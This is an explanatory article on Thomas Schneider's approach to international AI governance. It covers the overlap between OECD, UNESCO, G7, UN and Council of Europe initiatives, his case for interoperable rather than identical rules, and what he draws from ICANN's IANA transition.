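# Thomas Schneider on fragmentation and multistakeholder governance of AI

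## Who is Thomas Schneider, and which AI initiatives have to fit together?

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss ambassador who has worked on international internet policy since 2003 and, more recently, on rules for artificial intelligence. He chaired the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Since 2019 the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the UN General Assembly, a series of summits and the technical standards bodies have also produced principles, codes, reports or forums, and nobody is responsible for making them compatible. Fragmentation is the usual word for this spread of AI rules and forums over many bodies, with its risk of duplication or conflict.

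Schneider is mainly interested in how the initiatives fit together. The Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026) reports that in Geneva that July he stressed coherent and interoperable approaches, and concrete mechanisms that let public authorities put legal principles into practice.

### From domain names to AI

Schneider works for the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Thomas Schneider*, he has coordinated Switzerland's follow-up to the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) since 2003. The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners discuss internet policy but make no decisions. In 2017, Schneider organised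 the IGF's meeting in Geneva and co-chaired the group that advises on its programme. He also helped start a European and a Swiss counterpart.

From 2014 to 2017 Schneider chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Governments advise ICANN's board through the GAC but do not run the corporation. As chair, he helped settle the terms on which the United States gave up its oversight of the domain name system.

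His other main posts were in organisations where governments make the final decisions. He was a vice-chair of the OECD's digital policy committee from 2020 to 2022. At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, he sat on the bureau of the committee that did the preparatory work for an AI treaty, and then chaired its successor, the Committee on AI. In a Swissinfo profile, he attributes his success in such posts to necessity, saying that a small country can persuade others only with good arguments, better proposals and hard work.

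So he knows both standard ways of running an international process. In a multilateral process, governments decide among themselves, while a multistakeholder process also involves companies, civil society, engineers and academics. Bodies often mix the two. States negotiated the Convention, for example, but the Council of Europe notes that companies, civil society and academics contributed as observers. It therefore helps to check who can speak and who can vote in any body that calls itself multistakeholder.

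Sources disagree about Schneider's present titles, partly because old biographies stay online. The Council of Europe's July 2026 description is the most recent and precise. It lists him as Vice-Chair of its Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which now deals with AI, and Co-Director of International Affairs at OFCOM. ITU's *Making AI Safe in the Real World* (2026), the programme page for a session he moderated that month, shortens the OFCOM title to "Co-Director OFCOM", which makes it sound as if he runs the whole office. RegHorizon's *Thomas Schneider* gives the longer OFCOM title. The heading of his February speech, *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), adds the rank of Vice-Director.

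Schneider no longer chairs the Committee on AI. The ITU page lists him as chair from 2021 to 2024 and vice-chair until 2025, but Swissinfo dates the start of his chairmanship to 2022. The Swiss Economic Forum's *Thomas Schneider* says he led the treaty negotiations from April 2022 to April 2024.

### The initiatives

Only one entry in this table is a treaty, and it is not yet in force.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Binding? | Late 2026 |
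|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles and Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU in the partnership | No | Two new members this year |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO's 193 member states | No | Countries publishing self-assessments |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7, plus a Friends Group of 66 countries and regions | No | New company reporting form since May |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | No | Preliminary report out |
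| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with other groups | No | One more session, in May 2027 |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | No | Delhi in February 2026, Geneva in June 2027 |
| The Convention | 20 countries and the EU as signatories | Yes, once in force | One ratification; needs five |
| ISO, IEC and IEEE standards | National standards bodies, companies, engineers | Only where a law or contract requires them | In use; European standards on the way |

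The OECD, whose members are mostly rich market democracies, adopted the oldest of these texts, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. An OECD recommendation carries political weight but is not legally binding. According to the OECD, the G20, which includes China and Russia, drew its own AI principles from the text within a month. The OECD revised the recommendation in 2024.

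In July 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, which had started in 2020 with fifteen members, joined forces with the OECD, the only merger among these initiatives. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 member countries and the EU. Members include India, Brazil and Switzerland, but not China. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of every existing member. More than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society do the research. But companies and campaigners are only non-voting observers in the plenary, which approves the work programme and admits members.

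UNESCO has a much wider membership. Its 193 member states unanimously approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, according to the UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The Recommendation covers values, principles and policy actions for the whole life of an AI system, and the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a policy database, describes its implementation as voluntary. In practice, it produces assessments of how ready countries are for AI. UNESCO offers governments the assessment method, and the results come out one country at a time, with Bangladesh's in November 2025 and India's in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

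Both recommendations are addressed to governments, while the G7's Hiroshima process is aimed at the organisations that build advanced AI. According to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, Japan launched the process in May 2023, and by that October the G7 had issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework alongside the code, in which organisations describe how they manage risk. Reporting is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it.

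A second version followed in May 2026. It distinguishes model developers from firms that build applications on the models and firms that only use them, so that each answers the questions relevant to its role. The OECD (2026) says that more than 50 organisations have pledged to file a report. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but also many small French firms and a preparatory school, so the number of pledges is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI the reports will cover. Outside the G7, a Friends Group of 66 countries and regions supports the process, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Political attention may be fading, though. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 leaders'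 texts from Évian in June, three weeks after the relaunch, did not mention the process.

The UN came later and sought universal membership. An advisory body that the Secretary-General appointed in 2023 published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes it in its list of initiatives. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two rather fragile institutions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. Their preliminary report of July 2026 set out evidence in seven areas. Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought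 recommendations would politicise the evidence.

Governments discussed that report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society, academics and engineers. Who takes part matters because groups have different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

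The summits have even less formal structure, with no charter and no permanent secretariat. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next. Each host picks the guests and the theme, and the title has changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The meetings produce declarations and voluntary company pledges.

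Unlike all this voluntary material, the Convention is a legally binding treaty. Schneider calls it the Vilnius Convention, after the city where it opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle (Council of Europe, 2024). They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, give people remedies when AI violates their rights, and assess and manage risks. The Council of Europe offers an optional method for assessing and managing risks, called HUDERIA. The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. National defence falls outside the treaty, and states may exempt their national security activities. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial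 Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the Convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027 because of a three-month waiting period.

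Technical standards apply more directly to products and the companies that make them. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI known as SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. IEEE, an association of engineers, also publishes standards, including one on addressing ethical concerns during system design. Companies adopt these standards voluntarily until a law or a customer requires them. European law is starting to rely on such standards. Experts at the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise welcomed the approval of a first European standard supporting the EU's AI Act. The session Schneider moderated in Geneva that month treated SC 42's standards, the Convention and World Bank lending as layers of a single system.

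The list of initiatives is still growing, and the newer ones follow geopolitical lines. China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues counted 29 signatories in July, none of them Western. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories focused on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Several experts at the forum worried that the two together would turn the whole governance debate into a contest between blocs.

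### Making rules the same, or making them work together

Two remedies for fragmentation are often proposed, harmonisation and interoperability. Harmonisation means making the rules of different countries the same. The EU's AI Act does this, and its official title refers to "harmonised rules". Harmonisation works in the EU because its members share a legislature and a court. Interoperability is less demanding, and means that different legal or technical rules can work together without being identical.

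The Convention's rules on private companies are an example of interoperability in a legal text. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it can choose how, and it must declare its choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies directly. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". All three approaches can meet the same obligation. The drawbacks are that a company cannot learn from the Convention alone what it has to do in a given country, and that a party can choose weak measures and remain a party.

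On a smaller scale, interoperability can mean sharing definitions. Experts at the July forum noted that New York and California had coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, since reports that use different methods are hard to compare across borders.

The UN is still debating how similar AI rules need to be across the world. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In the remarks Xinhua carried, he did not say whether he meant a new set of rules or a way of connecting the existing ones. One speaker at the July forum had already favoured connecting them, and thought the UN's most plausible role was like an orchestra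 conductor's, coordinating existing bodies rather than writing new frameworks.

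## Why does he prefer many compatible rules to a single global one?

Schneider also wants to connect the existing rules, and he nearly always explains why with a comparison to engines. He made it at the IGF in Kyoto in 2023, several times in 2024, and again in New Delhi in February 2026, with little change.

### Engines and AI

Schneider compares AI to engines. People put engines into vehicles to move things, and into machines to produce food and other goods. Engines took over physical labour, and AI is now taking over cognitive labour. In Digital Watch's *Future-proofing global tech governance* (2023), the transcript of the Kyoto session, he adds that people reacted to engines much as they now react to AI. Home weavers near Zurich burned down a textile factory because they feared for their jobs. The canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900 and allowed them again only in 1925, after a popular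 vote. Since human beings change so slowly, he expects societies to build up rules for AI much as they did for engines.

In a June 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London think tank, Schneider points out that there is no single "engine law" and that most rules cover machinery and its uses rather than the engine itself. There are separate rules for fuel, infrastructure and the people who operate the machines. In his Delhi speech, transcribed as delivered in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he says there are thousands of technical, legal and unwritten norms, including some that protect the people whom the machines affect.

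How far countries harmonise these norms depends on the use. In Digital Watch's *Accelerating progress for unified digital cooperation* (2024), from the IGF in Riyadh, Schneider says that landing an airplane is the same at every airport in the world. Road rules differ even within Europe, but they are interoperable in his sense, because a British driver can still drive in Switzerland, on the other side of the road.

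He gives two reasons why aviation became so uniform. In Delhi he said that the industry is global, whereas people use cars locally. At another Riyadh session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), he said that passengers are content to trust experts because they cannot fly the plane themselves. In his view, the closer a risk comes to people's own abilities, the more they want to judge it for themselves. He contrasts Liverpool, where three rows of fences warn people away from the Mersey, with Basel, where thousands of people swim in the river among cargo ships and, he thinks, would refuse to obey a ban. He expects the same with AI. Patients will want strict common rules for surgical tools, but people may not want an expert or a government to judge the AI-generated content they use to express political views.

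Schneider concludes that AI rules should share a logic without being the same. In his written Delhi text, he hopes that national frameworks, "although not identical", will be "at least interoperable". He has aimed the argument at people who want one institution or one law to solve everything, and in Digital Watch's *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* he says these are normally politicians and the media. At least one politician agrees with him, since Visit in Rajasthan's *AI can't be regulated by single instrument* reports that Swiss President Guy Parmelin made the same comparison on behalf of the government.

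The British driver is a better example than Schneider suggests, because it shows how much work interoperability takes. Britain and Switzerland are both parties to a UN convention on road traffic, under which states recognise each other's driving licences. Without such an agreement, the driver would need to take a Swiss test. Even when countries have similar rules, they have to negotiate what each will accept from the others before those rules are compatible.

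### Where the Convention and HUDERIA fit

Schneider sees the Convention as part of the answer for AI. It sets general principles that each state fits into its own law, and he says it applies existing rights to AI rather than creating new ones. He wanted the text fairly abstract so that it would outlast the technology of 2024. He also prefers its phrase "graduated and differentiated approach" to the more common "risk-based", because risks vary between fields of use as well as in severity, even when the algorithm is the same.

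In Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), the Canadian official David Fairchild explains that most states had no AI legislation when negotiations on the treaty began. The negotiators were setting a minimum for laws that most states had not yet written, which is easier than reconciling existing ones. With engines, countries had to do much of the reconciling after their laws were in place.

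Schneider accepts a low minimum so that the treaty can be global. In his essay, he argues that more countries can join a more flexible text, and that Europeans had to realise they could not export a system built around the human rights court in Strasbourg. Some NGOs called the result watered down and partly blamed him, according to a notice on the University of Zurich's *AI regulation* page about a Swissinfo article.

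Schneider was the Convention's chief negotiator, but he does not expect it to be enough. He introduced it in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) as one key instrument among thousands, and in Delhi he called for more binding and non-binding norms for particular sectors.

HUDERIA is meant to connect the treaty to the work of engineers. A programmer cannot work out what to test from a principle such as non-discrimination, nor can a judge determine from a technical standard whether somebody's rights were respected. As Schneider described the method in Riyadh, an organisation first looks at the context in which it will use a system and does an initial risk analysis. It then asks the people concerned whether it has missed anything. After that it works through a fuller list of questions, plans what to do if a risk becomes real, and repeats the exercise as the technology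 changes.

Schneider thinks countries may be able to harmonise technical norms, but perhaps not their social and cultural expectations about risk, so HUDERIA leaves room for those expectations to differ. He uses the EU as an example of how hard it is to connect the two. In December 2024, he said the EU and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still struggling to understand each other, two years after the EU had asked them for standards to support the AI Act. HUDERIA might help, but regulators don't have to use it.

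He has said much less about the other initiatives. He has praised the OECD for bringing people together, and said that both it and UNESCO were cooperating on HUDERIA. In Delhi he listed ITU's AI for Good Summit, the UNESCO forums on AI ethics, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the results of earlier AI summits as things to build on. His main comment on the UN came in Kyoto, where he defended it by saying that nobody can blame the UN or ITU for poor results if their member states are unwilling to cooperate. The Delhi speech does not name the UN's new Scientific Panel or Global Dialogue. No statement by him on the G7's Hiroshima process could be found, although he shared a Riyadh panel with Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had chaired the G7 group behind it.

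The texts are more closely connected than his remarks suggest. The explanatory material that datenrecht.ch reproduces with the Convention lists the OECD and UNESCO recommendations among its sources. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, adds that the drafters took the Hiroshima principles and the EU's AI Act into account. This borrowing is probably the best evidence that many bodies can produce coherent rules without anyone in charge.

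### A hiring tool in three markets

Suppose that a company in Zurich sells software that ranks job applicants, and that it has customers in Switzerland, the EU and Japan.

The EU imposes the most requirements. Its AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the provider must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess whether the product complies with the law before selling it. The Act also affects Swiss companies active in the EU, according to the business association economiesuisse.

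Switzerland has no comparable law. *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a review by Schneider's office, BAKOM, identifies the transparency of AI-based decisions as a legal challenge. Data protection law already covers part of it. If software alone makes a decision with serious consequences for an applicant, the employer must generally say so and let the applicant ask for a human review. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Schneider said that a draft law due by the end of 2026 would focus on the public sector, but would also bind private companies where fundamental rights require it, for example on transparency.

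Japan relies mostly on guidance. In its 2025 AI law, it asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines, and its guidelines for business are voluntary. General laws on personal data and employment still apply to the tool.

All three markets have committed to the OECD Recommendation, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Convention and the AI Act use nearly the same definition, so the company's product is unlikely to count as AI under one and not the other. All three markets have also signed the Convention, but it is not yet in force and imposes no obligations on the company.

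The three jurisdictions still differ on whether the company must prove anything before it sells the tool, who checks the proof, what a rejected applicant can demand, and what happens when the company gets it wrong. One set of bias tests, one HUDERIA assessment and one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could serve as evidence in all three. But none would replace the assessment the EU requires, and the Convention does not oblige one country to accept another's approval. While the British driver needs only one licence, the Swiss company must satisfy each country separately, even though it can reuse its paperwork.

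The OECD has been working on part of this problem. At the Riyadh session on risk, its analyst Lucia Russo described guidance on what meeting an EU requirement means for a company's compliance in the United States or elsewhere. The guidance would make the differences easier to understand but would not remove them. A small company may well decide to follow the EU's rules and sell the same product everywhere. The result would resemble harmonisation, but under rules on which Switzerland and Japan had no vote.

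### The cost of many rules and many forums

Companies object to this repeated work. Maria Fernanda Garza of the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses worldwide, opened one of the Riyadh panels by saying that fragmentation creates uncertainty, disrupts cross-border digital trade, raises compliance costs and stifles innovation. She gave no figures, so it is hard to say how large the costs are. She called a single, centralised global structure unfeasible and wanted the existing expert bodies to work together within their mandates, so her complaint is that the interoperability Schneider wants does not exist yet.

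Fragmentation also occurs within a single country. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta warned at the session on risk that governments could add new AI rules to existing law on privacy, discrimination and child safety without explaining how the two relate. Schneider's approach does not prevent this. A system of thousands of norms, like the one for engines, may even encourage it unless somebody checks each new norm against the old ones.

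Cedric Sabbah, an Israeli justice ministry lawyer who moderated the Kyoto session, asked the panel whether fragmentation was "a feature or a bug", given that the ITU, UNESCO, the Human Rights Council, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU and the coming AI Safety Summit were all working on AI. Sheetal Kumar of the campaign group Global Partners Digital replied that it depends. She welcomed the diversity of several efforts that reinforce common principles, but said that competing frameworks that try to do the same job duplicate work and waste the limited time of the people who have to take part.

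By Kumar's test, the rules do better than the meetings. The Convention, the OECD Recommendation and the ISO standards do different jobs and borrow from each other. The forums overlap much more, since the IGF, the AI for Good Summit, the Global Dialogue and the AI summits all invite governments and companies to discuss AI in general. CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh* argues that the growing number of venues could sideline developing countries, many of which lack the staff to follow them all. Schneider's engine analogy explains why engines need many rules, but it gives no reason to hold several large conferences on the same subject. He recognises the problem, and in Delhi he promised to avoid duplication and to help communities with fewer resources find out what is happening where.

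### Are the most capable models more like aircraft?

Schneider himself has named the analogy's main weakness. In Kyoto, he noted that older technologies were material, so nobody could copy or move them quickly, or use a car from another continent. In his essay, he calls the analogy "far from perfect" because AI systems spread fast, cross borders almost instantly, learn, and sometimes puzzle even their creators.

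He concludes from this that AI rules must change faster, perhaps through "updates" or "releases" like those of software. Faster changes alone would not address harm that crosses borders. Lax car rules in one country mostly harm people who live there, but lax rules for a model that can help people attack computer networks can harm people anywhere, and no government can recall the model once its developer has published it for download. Competition makes this worse. LexBlog describes developers who have no incentive to limit their systems' capabilities because a rival would take advantage. In EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU raised a similar worry about a race to the bottom.

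Schneider gives air travel and heart surgery as examples of where people want common rules. By his reasoning, the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, should also have common rules, because they are global products whose users cannot judge whether they are safe. He does not say in these talks whether they should. Claybaugh made roughly this distinction in Riyadh. She saw companies and governments converging on common safety frameworks for frontier AI, while societies disagreed more about everyday uses such as decisions on goods and services.

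His rule of thumb that governments should regulate uses also works less well for these models. He sums up the rule in ITU's *AI Governance Day* as "It's not the engine; it's the function of the engine". But Claybaugh said that once Meta releases an open model, the company has "no idea" how people use it. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, rules on its proper uses come too late. Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines as well as aircraft, and the AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. Schneider's position can accommodate rules for the engines too. His 2026 Delhi text describes norms that regulate "not only the engines themselves" but also the machines around them.

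None of this shows that the world needs a central body, though several people have argued for one. Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people, comparing AI with nuclear weapons, wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Elliot Jones examined another model, the physics laboratory CERN, in an essay published alongside Schneider's in Krasodomski's *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024). A "CERN for AI" could bring together researchers from many countries, produce safety tests that companies have little reason to pay for, and negotiate access to the leading models.

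Jones also lists good reasons for doubt. Such a body would depend on the companies for information, and access to their models could create security risks. Some dangers appear only when people use a system. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which may not want to cooperate. He concludes that no single institutional model can cover every risk, and that the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the UN's climate panel may be better examples.

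The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets standards that national authorities enforce, and the climate panel assesses the science. None of the three makes all the rules for its field. So Schneider's argument against one institution for everything does not rule out one institution for one job. Aviation, his favourite example of harmonisation, has one. The UN's Scientific Panel already does something like the climate panel's work for AI, but no body yet sets worldwide safety standards for frontier models or inspects compliance with them.

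The alternative is a network, and Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists the G7's work, EU law, the national AI safety institutes, the standards bodies and the Convention among its existing pieces. In Kyoto, Sabbah suggested that specialised regulators, such as those for privacy or cybersecurity, could write rules among themselves instead of leaving everything to large general organisations. Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office thought countries would agree more easily on narrow technical questions than on values, and pointed out that airlines had developed common standards because their planes had to land in other countries. The UN has taken up some of this thinking. Its advisory body proposed strengthening interoperability between jurisdictions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*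 (2026) gives the plenary theme as "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

A network is easier to start because nobody has to give up power. For the same reason, it has trouble with a country that stays outside or does very little. An airline that ignores the common standards can lose its landing rights abroad, but an AI model can be used abroad without any such permission. If frontier models are as dangerous across borders as many researchers fear, a network would need a comparable penalty, such as an agreement to keep unsafe models out of members' markets. Even that would not stop people from downloading them. A central body would have the same problem if the United States or China refused to join, and Schneider's remark about the UN would apply to it too.

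## What does he take from ICANN and internet governance?

Schneider chaired the governments' committee at ICANN in 2016, when the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's core naming and numbering functions without passing it to another state or to the UN. He saw a multistakeholder network replace a single powerful government, and he still argues for open processes much as he did then.

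### How the United States gave up its role

The internet works because everyone relies on the same central registries of domain names, numerical addresses and technical codes. ICANN maintained these registries under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, a job known as the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also had to authorise every change to the root zone file, the master list of domain endings such as .com and .ch.

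In March 2014, the NTIA asked the organisations and people who run and use these systems to design a replacement for its role. It ruled out handing that role to a government or an intergovernmental body. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Reflections on the Evolution of the Multistakeholder Model* (2016), the transcript of a session in Mexico, the US official Lawrence Strickling says participants spent more than 26,000 hours on the plan and held over 600 meetings and calls. Opponents went to court in Texas hours before the contract was due to end, but it expired on 1 October 2016.

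The plan created an "empowered community" of ICANN's main constituencies to take on the job of keeping ICANN's board in check. It can remove board members and reject budgets or changes to the bylaws. Schneider had seen the need for something like this early on. In OXIL's *Exclusive interview*, just before he took over the GAC, he said that ICANN's readiness would depend on its transparency and accountability, and on whether its safeguards against "capture by special interests" were strong enough.

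### What the governments could not agree on

The governments in the GAC had two main disputes over the plan, one about their advice to the board and the other about their vote in the empowered community.

Under the old rules, the board could reject GAC advice by a simple majority, but it then had to look for a solution acceptable to both sides. The GAC made decisions by consensus but could switch to majority voting, a possibility the plan's drafters examined in a scenario called Stress Test 18. Domain Mondo (2015) quotes their fear that a majority of governments could approve advice restricting free expression online, which ICANN would have to consider and respond to. They therefore proposed that the board would have to negotiate only over advice to which no government had formally objected. In return, rejecting such advice would take 60% of the board.

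Governments were wary, and in the ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2015), issued in Dublin that October, they insisted that any new system "must preserve the current role of governments in ICANN". They agreed that advice should reflect a consensus but thought each committee should define consensus for itself. They also recalled an earlier recommendation that the board should need a two-thirds majority to reject their advice. The final plan set the threshold lower, at 60%.

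The quarrel only partly resembled earlier fights between North and South, a comparison made in Intellectual Property Watch's *Governments' role in management of internet in question at ICANN meeting* (2015). Teleanu's *ICANN55* (2016) lists France with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Peru among the governments that objected to outsiders setting the GAC's working methods. Murphy's *Governments still split on ICANN accountability plan, but will not block it* (2016) adds Portugal. Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the European Commission replied that the GAC could still send the board divided advice, but could not expect the board to mediate between governments.

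The other dispute concerned a limit on the GAC's vote, known as the carve-out. For example, if the board follows the governments' consensus advice to block a new domain ending and the rest of the community challenges that decision, the GAC may not vote on the challenge. This prevents governments from having two chances to influence the outcome, first as advisers and then as voters. Some governments considered the rule discriminatory because no other group faced a similar limit. Others, including Australia and Britain, were uneasy about the GAC having a vote at all and preferred it to remain an adviser.

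The GAC had to take a position at its meeting in Marrakech in March 2016. According to Teleanu, it considered supporting the plan, letting it go ahead while recording some governments' concerns, or stating that it had no agreed position. Switzerland was among the countries that wanted to support the plan. After several days of talks, the governments chose to let it go ahead. In the ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2016), they supported most of the recommendations, recorded that they had no consensus on the advice rule or the carve-out, and said they had "no objection" to sending the plan to the board. They were also willing to vote in the empowered community, on conditions they would settle among themselves.

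The compromise worked because a government could decline to endorse the plan without stopping it. It also depended on a shared aim, as nobody wanted to block the end of US oversight, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Governments agree to ICANN accountability proposals giving green light for IANA transition* (2016). But the objectors lost on the substance, because the plan went forward with both disputed rules in it.

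In Hyderabad that November, Schneider said that nobody got exactly what they wanted, but that the community agreed on "something that we can all live with" (ICANN, *GAC Update on IANA Transition*, 2016). Iran's delegate complained at the same meeting that the GAC had received only minimal power. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller had instead worried that the GAC's growing role could bring ICANN under government influence through obscure changes to its bylaws.

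### Why he wants everyone at the table

A month after Hyderabad, at the session in Mexico, Schneider said he had learned that people will accept a result they cannot know in advance if they trust the process. They trust it, he said, when it includes everyone and gives each participant a clear role. He compared this with Swiss democracy, and said that such processes are painful but the most sustainable he has experienced.

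He was speaking only about ICANN, and Strickling suggested at that session that the same approach might help with artificial intelligence. Schneider made a broader argument at the IGF opening in June 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Welcome to Norway!* (2025). He said that decisions about digital tools affect people whom the decision-makers may not think of, so a more inclusive discussion leads to better and more balanced decisions. He joked that governments hardly need outside views because voters have already elected them, then added that this was "unfortunately not true".

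In his work on AI, the idea appears most concretely in HUDERIA's step of consulting the people concerned. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, draws similar lessons from the internet and adds that developing countries need to be involved from the beginning.

Schneider claims that inclusion makes people accept decisions and that it makes the decisions better. The IANA transition is fair evidence for the first claim, because governments that disliked parts of the plan let it pass, although the court case in Texas shows that the evidence is imperfect. For the second claim, he relies mostly on Swiss referendums. He says their results are usually better because voters have to take sides and live with what they choose. People at the IGF do neither, so he would need other evidence that open discussion without a vote also improves decisions.

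He admits that the transition was less inclusive than it should have been. Some people lacked the resources to take part, and others could not follow the process. He thinks governments should make it easier for those who are missing to participate.

### How far is AI like the domain name system?

ICANN coordinates a technical system that everyone needs to keep working. If two rival registries gave the same domain name to different owners, users could type the same address and reach different websites. So nearly everyone gains from agreeing on a single list, even governments that agree on little else. By contrast, a company can train and sell an AI model without entering it in any shared registry, and a government that walks out of talks on AI can keep using the technology.

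Several people at the session in Mexico saw that ICANN was unusual. Alejandro Pisanty of the National University of Mexico had studied multistakeholder processes in many fields and found that governments usually end up doing the voting when these processes manage something critical. Brazil's delegate, Benedicto Fonseca, supported the multistakeholder approach but did not think cyber defence or cybercrime could use the same arrangement as the IANA transition. Lise Fuhr of the European telecom operators' association said a tangible goal had made the work easier.

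Even internet specialists could not always repeat the success. After a well-regarded conference in Brazil in 2014, the World Economic Forum invited governments, companies and others to join a permanent follow-up called the NETmundial Initiative. Strickling said it never got going, mainly because business and the Internet Society did not support a project that others had designed from the top down.

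The IANA transition gives little reason to expect that an open process could produce binding AI rules by consensus. Schneider's claim that discussion reveals what decision-makers have overlooked applies better to AI, because it does not depend on a shared technical system. In AI, the closest parallels to ICANN's work are probably narrow tasks such as agreeing on what counts as an incident, where everyone benefits from using the same definition.

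Another difficulty is that an open forum favours large companies, which can afford to attend every meeting. At the Mexico session, Fuhr said that even among businesses, only "a very elite part" was active in ICANN. The imbalance may be worse in AI. In the Digital Watch transcript from Kyoto, the Uruguayan professor Carolina Aguirre points out that companies are developing some of the new technologies in private, whereas the internet was originally much more open. Outsiders therefore depend on the companies for basic facts about their systems.

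Schneider answered in Norway that forums need ways to hold decision-makers in government and industry to account. He recommended the São Paulo guidelines of 2024, which can be used to measure how transparent, balanced and inclusive a multistakeholder process is. Measuring this could show that companies are dominating a forum, but it would not give anybody power over them. ICANN's reform went further by letting the community remove ICANN's board, a power that no multistakeholder forum has over an AI company.

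### Civil society and the drafting of the Convention

Schneider's principle was hard to uphold in his own negotiations. In 2023, the states negotiating the Convention moved the drafting into a group that civil society organisations could not join, though these organisations remained observers in the full committee, which Schneider chaired.

There is a case for leaving observers out of the drafting, since only states can ratify a treaty and their delegates may find it easier to make concessions when interest groups are not listening. Strickling had said in Mexico that some processes described as multistakeholder are really consultations, because the participants do not make the final decision. The Convention was always a consultation in this sense, but excluding observers from the drafting made it a weaker one. They could no longer hear the arguments for a particular wording or answer them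 before governments had settled on a compromise.

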